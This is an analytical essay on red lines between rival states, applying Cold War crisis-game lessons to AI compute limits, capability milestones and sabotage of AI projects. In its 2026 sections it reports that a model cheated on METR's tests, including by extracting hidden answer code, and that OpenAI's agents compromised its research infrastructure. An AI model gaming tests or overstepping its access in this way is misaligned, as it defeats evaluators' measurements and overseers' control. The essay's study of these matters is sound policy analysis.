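Escalation divided the Blue teams more than any other issue. Some players wanted "continuous" escalation, which meant adding as little as possible to what they were already doing. They argued that small steps would test Red's intentions without committing Blue to much, preserve Blue's options, change Red's interests least and give Red more chances to back down. Others objected that Red could predict small steps and match them, particularly where it had the stronger local forces. They preferred "quantum" escalation, or jumps large enough that Red couldn't calculate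 what might come next.

The teams compromised by starting with small steps and planning a large jump if those failed. Red answered each move with a similar one, which required no judgement about what Blue was thinking. After a few rounds, Blue concluded that more small steps were useless and made a large jump without further testing Red's intentions. Averch and Lavin thought the result was often too little pressure at low levels of violence and too much at higher ones. Red wanted only minor gains, and by matching every move it took risks far greater than those gains justified.

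Neither side used red lines to stop this. Both made general threats about the risk of a wider war, but they usually avoided threatening a particular action if the other side failed to meet a demand. The players reasoned that a specific threat would stake both governments' prestige on not backing down and could provoke a counter-threat. The opponent would also know exactly what to expect, when uncertainty might deter him better.

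Averch and Lavin partly blamed their own rules for the escalation. The two sides could communicate only through formal notes and a hotline, and the control team screened both. Ambassadors could not talk privately, and governments had no informal agents whose words they could disown. A team that tried to calm things down therefore tended to look weak. Averch and Lavin accepted that a real crisis might escalate much more slowly, but left open whether it would stop at a lower level.

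The different starting points may matter as much as the rules. Kaysen and McNaughton faced an uprising that neither wanted, so both could gain by ending it. In the first two RAND games, Red already held something that Blue wanted back, and returning to the old position meant defeat for Red.

### The limits of the Korean War

Theorists of limited war in these years had a recent example in Korea. American aircraft bombed North Korea heavily from 1950 to 1953, but they had orders not to attack enemy fighter bases across the Yalu River in China. Communist aircraft left alone the American bases in Japan and the port of Pusan, where much of the United Nations army's equipment came ashore. Each side could see the other's rear area and mostly avoided attacking it, although the two sides never negotiated these limits.

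Some of this may have been weakness, since the main communist fighter, the MiG-15, had a short range. American pilots also sometimes broke the limits by chasing enemy aircraft over the Yalu. But the river was still useful as a limit because everyone knew where it was, and a pilot who crossed it couldn't claim that the border was somewhere else.

The 38th parallel, the old boundary between North and South Korea, was just as easy to find on a map, but it didn't keep the war from widening. In October 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed it. Officials in Washington discounted the warning, the troops crossed, and China entered the war. Both governments knew where the line was, but they didn't share an expectation about what would happen if American troops crossed it.

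Korea also complicates the rule against direct fire. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots there, in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials had good evidence of this and kept quiet about it. The rule that survived was therefore only that neither government would openly admit its forces were fighting the other's. As long as both kept the secret, neither had to respond as if war had begun.

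### How well these lines hold

A line restrains both sides best when it is obvious without explanation, nobody can cross it gradually, and both sides can tell when someone has crossed it, agree on what the crossing means, and fear what comes next.

Borders do well on the first of these and badly on the second, because an army can send just a patrol across, or an aircraft for ten minutes, or somebody else's troops. A tank division is easier to detect than a few men at night. What a crossing means depends on whether both governments accept the border and the rights that go with it, and for the road to Berlin they did not. The fear of a crossing also varies from border to border, as the Yalu and the 38th parallel show.

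The first exchange of fire between the superpowers is a stronger line. Soldiers have either shot at each other or they haven't, and it takes only a few of them to cross the line. Both sides feared the consequences. The concealment in Korea and the restraint at Checkpoint Charlie suggest that the line meant much the same to Moscow as to Washington. I think it is still weaker than the nuclear threshold, because governments can hide a small clash, dispute who started it or fight through allies, and a junior soldier can open fire on his own initiative.

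### A crisis in three agreed stages

Governments can write their thresholds down in advance, and Schelling took part in a game, with French, British, German and American players, that tested how much difference this would make. The players' governments had agreed that a crisis would go through three stages and had settled what was to happen in each.

The game lasted about two and a half days. At the end, everyone agreed that the new procedure had mainly changed what players argued about, from what they should do next to what stage they were in. Schelling said that they went through the same arguments as before, but now in terms of whether the conditions that committed them to act had arisen.

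A player who thought the measures planned for stage two were reckless would argue that the crisis was still in stage one, where without the procedure he would simply have called the measures reckless. A colleague who wanted those measures would read the same reports and conclude that stage two had begun the day before. The agreement had fixed what followed from each stage, but people still had to decide when a stage had begun, and they brought all their disagreements to that decision.

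The evidence is one man's memory of one game, and the plan was an agreement among allies about their own actions, not a way to tell an enemy where to stop. Still, if four friendly governments with the same document can't agree on whether a condition has arisen, two hostile ones should find it even harder, since each will suspect the other of choosing the reading that suits it.

Writing the stages down might have helped if each had begun with an event that nobody could mistake. If a hypothetical stage began with "serious interference with access to Berlin", players could argue about whether a long delay at a checkpoint counted. They would have much less to argue about if it began when Soviet troops fired on an Allied convoy. Players might still have disagreed about whether to carry out the agreed response, but they would have been arguing about the response rather than whether the stage had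 begun.

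## The size of a training run as a line

The players in Schelling's three-stage game agreed on what to do in each stage but argued about which stage they were in. A numerical limit seems to avoid that argument. If two governments treated some amount of computation as the most that either could use to train an AI model, they would only have to count the computation used to know whether either had exceeded the limit.

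### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. An increase from 10^25 to 10^26 is therefore tenfold.

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

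Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model (its weights, once training ends), and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

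This is above the mark of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and below the mark of 10^26 in American rules.

The formula can mislead an outsider because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An analyst who knew the total number of parameters but not the number used per token would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European mark.

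Someone who knows nothing about the model can instead estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one A100, an Nvidia AI chip, does 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. The later H100 is about three times as fast. At 40% of full speed, which is realistic for a large run, about 33,000 H100s would take three months to reach 10^26 operations.

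### The marks in law and in a draft treaty

No two governments have agreed on a limit to training compute. A company that crosses a compute threshold set in law has to test, report and protect its model, but it may continue training.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York use the same 10^26 threshold. Both states count later training of the model as well as the original run, according to AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 (2025) and the text of New York's RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate.

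The much lower limits in the table come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, and their limits would bind states.

| Rule | Mark in FLOP | What crossing it triggers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Heim and Koessler |
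| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | The developer had to notify the government, report how it protected the weights and share the results of safety tests | Heim and Koessler |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers must also publish a safety framework | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident; large developers must also file a disclosure statement | New York State Senate |
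| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 | The state must report the run beforehand and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Scher and colleagues |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^23 | Ban on further training of an existing model | Scher and colleagues |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban on the training run | Scher and colleagues |

The American penalties are small compared with the cost of a large training run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists a maximum of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions. These laws are designed to give officials information about large runs, not to stop them.

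The draft treaty would require a state to show its training code and data to an international technical body before any run above 10^22. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The technical body could also order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

### What a rival could check

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Developers can estimate compute beforehand, and they have good reason to, because they must reserve and pay for the chips. California's law already relies on this by counting a company as a frontier developer once it has started a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if the run is still far below that number.

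Compute is also easier for outsiders to verify than most facts about a model. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data. That might satisfy a regulator, but a Chinese official would probably not accept an American cloud company's word about an American laboratory, so a limit between states needs other methods of verification.

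A site with 33,000 chips needs a large building and tens of megawatts of electricity, and foreign intelligence services can look for both. However, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's limit, would need only about 330 H100s for the same three months, so satellites become less useful as the limit is lowered.

The treaty therefore has rules about chips as well as runs. States would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to inspection. They would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A smaller cluster could escape monitoring, but even 16 H100s would take about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP.

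Scher and colleagues would look for chips a state had not declared by combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then have to establish whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. At first this would require people with physical access to the machines. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work, but the technology is at an early stage.

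Without inspectors, a rival could estimate how fast a site can compute, but not how long a run had lasted or what the chips were doing. People on the far bank can see a patrol cross a river, but a training run would pass 10^26 operations with no visible change outside the building.

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over how to interpret words. As a precedent, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap made the limit clear, but the two governments still argued about whether it had been broken, because they had to estimate the size of each other's explosions from seismic waves. American officials spent years accusing the Soviets of exceeding the cap, and the treaty came into force only in 1990, after both sides had agreed on better ways to measure.

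### How the number loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, a 27-fold reduction. A state could then build it without reaching even the European threshold.

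Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that this requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months, or a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed about four times a year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

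After three years of the slowest gain in that range, training the 10^26 model would still take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. With the fastest gain, it would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the level at which MIRI's treaty bans training outright.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but if the next large improvement arrives suddenly, two governments may keep observing a compute limit that no longer protects either of them.

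Legislators expected some of this. The European Commission must change its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and California will review its definitions every year from 2027. But rivals would have to renegotiate their limit each time, and the side with the better algorithms would gain from delay. They might also disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler note that greater efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold, while evidence that models just above it are harmless is a reason to raise it.

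MIRI's treaty deals with the problem by also restricting research on more efficient algorithms. For runs above 10^22, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because otherwise the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch would also shrink threefold each year. It would fall from sixteen H100s to less than one in three years. The restriction would make the compute limit last longer, but states would have to check what thousands of researchers were working on, which is much harder than counting chips.

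Training after the main run poses another problem. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because later training usually added only about 1% to the total computation. That reason has since weakened. One form of later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeed. In July 2025 the AI company xAI announced that it had trained its model Grok 4 this way on the same scale as its main run.

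The six-operations formula doesn't fit this kind of training well. A model may have to produce many failed attempts for every useful correction, and people could disagree about whether the failures count as training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a dispute over whether thresholds should cover later training and everyday use. Developers can also resume training months after a model seemed finished, so it's unclear when a run has ended.

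Some of a model's ability now comes from computation at the time of use. A model that can work longer on a hard problem often finds a better answer without further training. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) tries to cover this with a second limit. Its example caps training at 10^27 FLOP and running the model at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Computation at the time of use does not convert to training computation at a fixed rate. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cautions that the amount of training it can replace may differ from task to task.

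Developers can also use a large model to train a small one, which is called distillation. The small model inherits much of the large one's ability but needs far less compute of its own. New York's original act covered such models, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains, but the amended definition leaves them out. *Keep the Future Human* would add the large model's compute to the small one's total. An inspector could calculate this total only if he knew which large model the developer had used, and someone who had stolen that model's weights would be unlikely to reveal it.

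A state could also spread one run across several sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in more than one datacentre, so this is already practical for companies with good connections between their datacentres. The total number of operations stays the same, but ten sites with 3,300 chips each are less conspicuous than one with 33,000. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and the speed of the links between them.

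A larger training run does not always produce a more capable model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of computing in AI, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have found that additional training of a smaller model was more effective than another very large main run. A compute limit set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5. Epoch expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary. Even a temporary reversal could mislead a government that judged the danger of its rival's training runs by their size.

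### A regulator's filter and a limit between rivals

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and argue that regulators should use it only as a first filter, to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Testing would then determine what precautions the developers of those models must take. They also distinguish better algorithms from evasion, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* also accepts that the measure is imperfect, but values how easily it identifies systems of concern in advance.

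This is a good defence of the laws. If a regulator wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra paperwork, and the regulator can correct the mistake the next year. The defence is much weaker in an AI crisis, where a state might sabotage a datacentre because it believed its rival had passed the limit. A crude first filter is useful if a careful second step follows, but governments in a crisis may not have time for that step.

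A better argument for compute as a line between states, which its defenders seldom make, is that a stopping place doesn't have to measure danger accurately. The Yalu worked as a limit because both sides could use it, even though it was not the exact point at which bombing became intolerable to China. If the United States and China each expected the other to stop at 10^26 FLOP, that limit might restrain them even if the most dangerous model turned out to need only half as much. But the Yalu went on separating the same two territories, while the compute needed to build a dangerous system could fall. If a rival could build the feared system with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, stopping at 10^26 would not reassure anyone.

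A compute limit also has trouble with the first of the five tests, because no number is obvious without explanation. Round numbers attract people, and nearly everyone who proposes a limit chooses a power of ten, but they choose different ones. MIRI's draft sets the ban at 10^24, the campaign group PauseAI has proposed 10^25, and *Keep the Future Human* gives 10^27 as an example. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling noted that "no gas" is a much simpler limit than "some gas", which leaves both sides asking how much. Every limit on the size of a run has the same problem. The laws may help a little by making 10^25 and 10^26 familiar. According to Heim and Koessler, an early draft of a Chinese AI law also used training compute as one criterion for "critical AI", so the measure at least means something to experts in both countries.

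The greatest weakness of a compute limit is that it can be crossed gradually. A training run approaches the limit one operation at a time, and the last operation before it is no different from the first one after it. This is ideal for salami tactics, because a government could go 5% over and call it a counting error, or stop just short and continue with reinforcement learning under another name.

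The two sides would depend almost entirely on inspection to tell whether someone had crossed the limit. Inspectors with access to the chips and the training code could probably check a compute limit better than soldiers could monitor a long border. Without that access, each side would rely on estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and a government that already feared its rival would tend to believe the higher figure.

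The two sides would also dispute what crossing the line meant, and neither has much experience that would make it fear a crossing. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1 in China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in the United States. A ban at that level would require both countries to return to a limit they had already passed without any visible disaster. States have accepted limits of this kind before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But they negotiated that limit, and it is difficult to imagine two governments settling on one during a crisis without talking to each other.

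Datacentres may offer a better line than training runs. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that a useful red line is one that a rival can monitor, that states can communicate clearly, and that nobody can avoid crossing on the way to the forbidden result. He suggests drawing it earlier than the training run, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres. If states had promised to declare all their large clusters, finding a hidden one would reveal a fairly clear violation, and nobody would need to know how many operations it had done. Parties to MIRI's draft treaty would also agree in advance to assume that any unauthorised training above the limits was aimed at superintelligence.

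An undeclared datacentre would be harder to explain away than a run that was 5% too large. But this line exists only if governments agree to declare their clusters, and it would bring many ordinary datacentres under inspection. The line also depends on dangerous training continuing to need thousands of chips in one or a few places.

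## Capability milestones as a line

A compute limit covers only one input to a dangerous AI system, and it loses its meaning as developers learn to build such systems with less compute. Governments could instead draw the line at a capability milestone, such as carrying out AI research without human help. That line would mean the same thing however few chips a developer needed to reach it.

### Automated AI research

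Fully automated AI research is the milestone people propose most often. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call it an "intelligence recursion", because AI systems would design their own successors. They distinguish it from research where AI only assists people. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks described the red line as a fleet of thousands of AIs doing research with no human involvement.

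One reason for the choice is that a small lead could come to matter much more. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States. The country behind can live with that gap while both advance at an ordinary pace. But if one country's AIs began to do several years' worth of research in six months, the same gap might leave its rival helpless. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that AI companies expect something like this, and cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. They also think people would be more likely to lose control of systems they had little part in designing.

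Hendrycks argued that a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and sabotage it. He and Khoja later wrote that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Large datacentres are hard to protect, and most AI companies have such poor security that a well-resourced state could find out what they were doing. If all this is right, a rival would have warning and time to act.

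The milestone has two advantages over a compute limit. People can state it without choosing a number, and both governments have good reason to fear what comes after it. The main dispute is whether anyone could tell that a rival had reached it.

### The case against the milestone

David Abecassis of MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Four concern the threat, such as whether the other side believes it and whether that side would lose more from it than it would gain from the forbidden act. The other three are his tests for a red line: nobody can reach the forbidden result without crossing it, a rival can monitor it, and states can communicate it clearly.

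Abecassis thinks automated research is a poor red line by these standards, partly because AI takes over research gradually. Each new model speeds up researchers a little more than the last. Suppose AI writes a tenth of a company's code one year and most of it the next, then starts to suggest experiments, and later chooses which ones to run. A foreign official who said the company had crossed the line would have to explain why it hadn't crossed it a month earlier.

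Wildeford and Delaney also say that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. They ask where China would draw a red line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence.

A second problem is that developers can produce AI research skill without aiming to. AI research involves a lot of programming, so a model that is much better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. A ban on AI research skill would therefore cover many ordinary products, although Hendrycks and his co-authors want ordinary AI progress to continue.

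Third, a model can cross this line after it has been tested. Later training can add capabilities, which is also a problem for a compute limit, and so can software that lets a finished model use tools and work on a problem for hours. A test in March might correctly find that a model can't do research alone, and the same model might be able to do it in June. Abecassis adds that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be, even at something as narrow as finding software vulnerabilities.

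Hendrycks's version of the line avoids some of this because it forbids an activity, which has a beginning, rather than an ability that grows slowly. A country could own a model capable of research without crossing the line, as long as it didn't set thousands of copies to work without people.

However, this puts the line at the last possible moment. A developer whose agents already write ordinary software could turn them to AI research by changing their instructions. Abecassis calls this a short "breakout" distance, and he thinks a recursion might move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. An earlier line, at the development of a capable model, would allow more time, but it would catch too much and bring back the problems of general skill and later improvement.

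Foreign governments would also be judging this from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The United States had watched Chinese AI for years, yet senior officials from two administrations said the model surprised them. Chips and datacentres are the easiest things to watch, but DeepSeek owed its success partly to better algorithms, which are harder to see. Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly think it was close to superintelligence, or might miss a new design that had brought it close.

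A rival might also see the evidence and not act on it. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, notes that superintelligence has a much murkier definition and threshold than a nuclear bomb. If admitting that a rival was about to build superintelligence would force a government to risk war, that government would be strongly tempted to decide that nothing much is happening.

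### Refining the line through talks

Hendrycks and Khoja answered some of these critics in September 2025, arguing that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines and that ambiguity can even help. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Courts also enforce laws that depend on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example of a threshold that would not shape a rival's expectations.

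Neither comparison fits automated research very well. An attacker may not know how large a blackout would provoke a nuclear response, but everyone would notice the blackout, whereas a rival may not be able to see automated research at all. A vague law works because a judge eventually decides what it means. Two governments in an AI crisis would have no judge, and each would tend to interpret the line in its own favour.

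The more important point in the reply is that states could start with an ambiguous line and refine it by continuing to tell each other how they would respond to particular developments. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by a *Superintelligence Strategy* co-author, proposes official talks, unofficial talks between experts, and confidence-building measures. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all this failed, the rival would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

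Regular talks seem better suited to AI than a one-time document, because the technology changes so quickly. But Schelling's three-stage game suggests that talks can achieve only so much, since even allies argued about which stage they were in. Talks would probably help most if they replaced "automated research" with specific events that both sides could observe.

Some of those events would require inspections to detect. *Superintelligence Strategy* holds that a state can demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the threat is supposed to follow from crossing a red line, and a state can't tell whether a rival has crossed this one without inspections. The state would first have to threaten something broader, such as projects that aren't obviously dangerous, and he expects states to resist that kind of blackmail.

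Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if automated research turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, the same inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. This brings them somewhat closer to Abecassis, who wants an earlier line anyway. The two sides still disagree about how to get access for inspectors and whether the late line is worth relying on in the meantime.

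### Measuring the milestone in 2026

By 2026, researchers and companies were trying to measure how far AI had come towards doing research. Their results give some idea of the evidence a rival would have.

The nonprofit METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In June, METR (2026) published three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. It exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

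| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. In working time, the lowest is about a day and a half and the highest is nearly seven weeks. The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

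METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend didn't suggest it was far ahead of its rivals. This is a point in the milestone's favour, since evaluators could still rule out that the model had reached it when their main measurement had failed. This was probably easier because the model still seemed some way off. If a later model came close, the difference between 11 hours and 270 might decide whether it had reached the milestone.

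The evaluators also had access that no foreign government would get. OpenAI gave them the finished model, a second version for testing, the model's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents. In return, they worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR said these terms had not changed its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, and a Chinese official would have even less reason to rely on it.

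Anthropic has tried to measure the milestone internally, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. An AI at AL5 would find the problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

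In August 2026, by this measure, Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. AI either collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was at AL5. Anthropic was assessing its own progress. It chose the evidence, which included internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledged using its own models to rate the work. Even if the figures are accurate, it is unclear what they imply about the milestone. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* observes that the disclosure left unclear how close Anthropic thinks it is to AI that can build its own successor.

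The rise from under 1% to 26% was very fast, taking six months, but it doesn't provide a place to stop because nothing obvious distinguishes 26% from 20% or 35%. Critics of *Superintelligence Strategy* predicted gradual progress, and gradual progress can also be fast.

A comparison with Hendrycks's own description of the line is less reassuring. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, so the fleet of thousands he describes already exists. Anthropic says these agents do not work without people, but a foreign intelligence service would find that part of the description hardest to check, because 30,000 agents could use the same chips and electricity with or without supervision.

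The best candidate for a salient line on this scale is probably zero. "No AI research without a person in charge" is simple in the way Schelling thought "no gas" was, and Anthropic says it has not yet crossed that line. But developers could keep a person formally in charge while reducing what that person does, and they have a reason to, because people are becoming the slow part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

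Automated systems at Anthropic screen every action its agents take, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those cases a week reach a person. Staff also direct and supervise the agents in their daily work, so these reviews aren't the only human oversight. Even so, two governments could argue for a long time about how much a person must understand before their approval counts.

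Research could also speed up greatly before anyone reached AL5. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument about automated research did not account for this possibility. If the objection is right, a country could respect the line at zero and still gain the runaway lead that the line was supposed to prevent.

It is uncertain how much faster research has become. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures, because research has other bottlenecks, including the supply of chips.

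OpenAI has its own milestone, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this milestone, though over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's "intern" and a system that "leads" in Anthropic's sense may be much the same thing or quite different. If two companies in the same city use different milestones, a line between Washington and Beijing would need a good deal of explaining, and a salient line is supposed to be clear without it.

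### When developers reached their own lines

AI companies have also set capability thresholds for themselves and made promises about what they will do when they reach them. Two of these were tested in 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. On 7 August the company had preliminary evidence that its newest model, Astra, might have reached Critical in cyberattack skills, and it said publicly that it could not rule this out. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

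OpenAI had complete access to its own model and still needed 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a definite answer. A rival government might never get one. It would then have to choose between treating "cannot rule out" as crossing the line, which could mean attacking a harmless project, and waiting for proof that might not come.

Reaching the level changed how OpenAI handled the model, but it didn't stop the work. From 7 August, researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concluded that when new controls restrict one use of computing power, researchers will find others. A rival watching the datacentres from outside could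 easily have missed the restriction.

The company had reacted more sharply a few weeks earlier, in July, when it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in connection with a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. It shut down its training system, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, though some other research continued. This is only one case, and the break-in did actual damage, while the Critical level was an estimate of what a model might do. But it fits the pattern in the crisis games, where players found it easier to stop at an event than at a point on a scale.

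Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. By June it was calling for an externally verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development across several companies and countries. The Next Web reports that Anthropic argued a pause by one company alone would only change who was in the lead.

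These cases don't show that states would abandon their lines as readily. A company that sets its own threshold also decides whether it has reached it, chooses the consequences and can rewrite the rule. No rival was threatening to sabotage Anthropic if it went ahead, so its decision isn't evidence of whether such a threat would work. OpenAI's threshold allowed Astra's release but called for stronger precautions, and the company took some.

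Anthropic's reason does apply to states, however. A government that stopped at a milestone while its rival carried on would also fall behind, and the stakes would be higher than lost customers. One side can observe a nuclear threshold for a while even if it doubts the other will, because fighting with conventional weapons for another day may not be fatal. If automated research can turn a short lead into a permanent one, stopping alone is much more dangerous. The companies' experience is therefore fairly good evidence against lines that only one side observes, but weak evidence about lines that both sides share.

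Company thresholds also don't commit the governments that rivals worry about. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were urging slower development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that an American company's threshold was a very poor guide to where the United States would stop.

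## Lines on acts against a rival's AI project

Limits on compute and capabilities restrict the country building the AI. A line such as "no missiles at datacentres" would instead restrict its rivals, by ruling out some of the ways they might stop the project. Everyone can see when a missile strike has happened, which gives this line an advantage over limits on compute or capabilities. Governments also have long experience of some of these acts, so an older line might already cover them.

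### MAIM's escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an AI project as a ladder from spying to open war. They name the boundaries between the steps, such as a "kinetic threshold" between cyberattacks and physical ones, but naming a boundary won't by itself make rivals stop there. The last column below adds the older lines that each step might cross.

| Step | Examples | Older lines it might cross |
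|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | None |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | None, while the damage stays hidden |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a datacentre's cooling or power | Deaths, if the damage spreads beyond the site |
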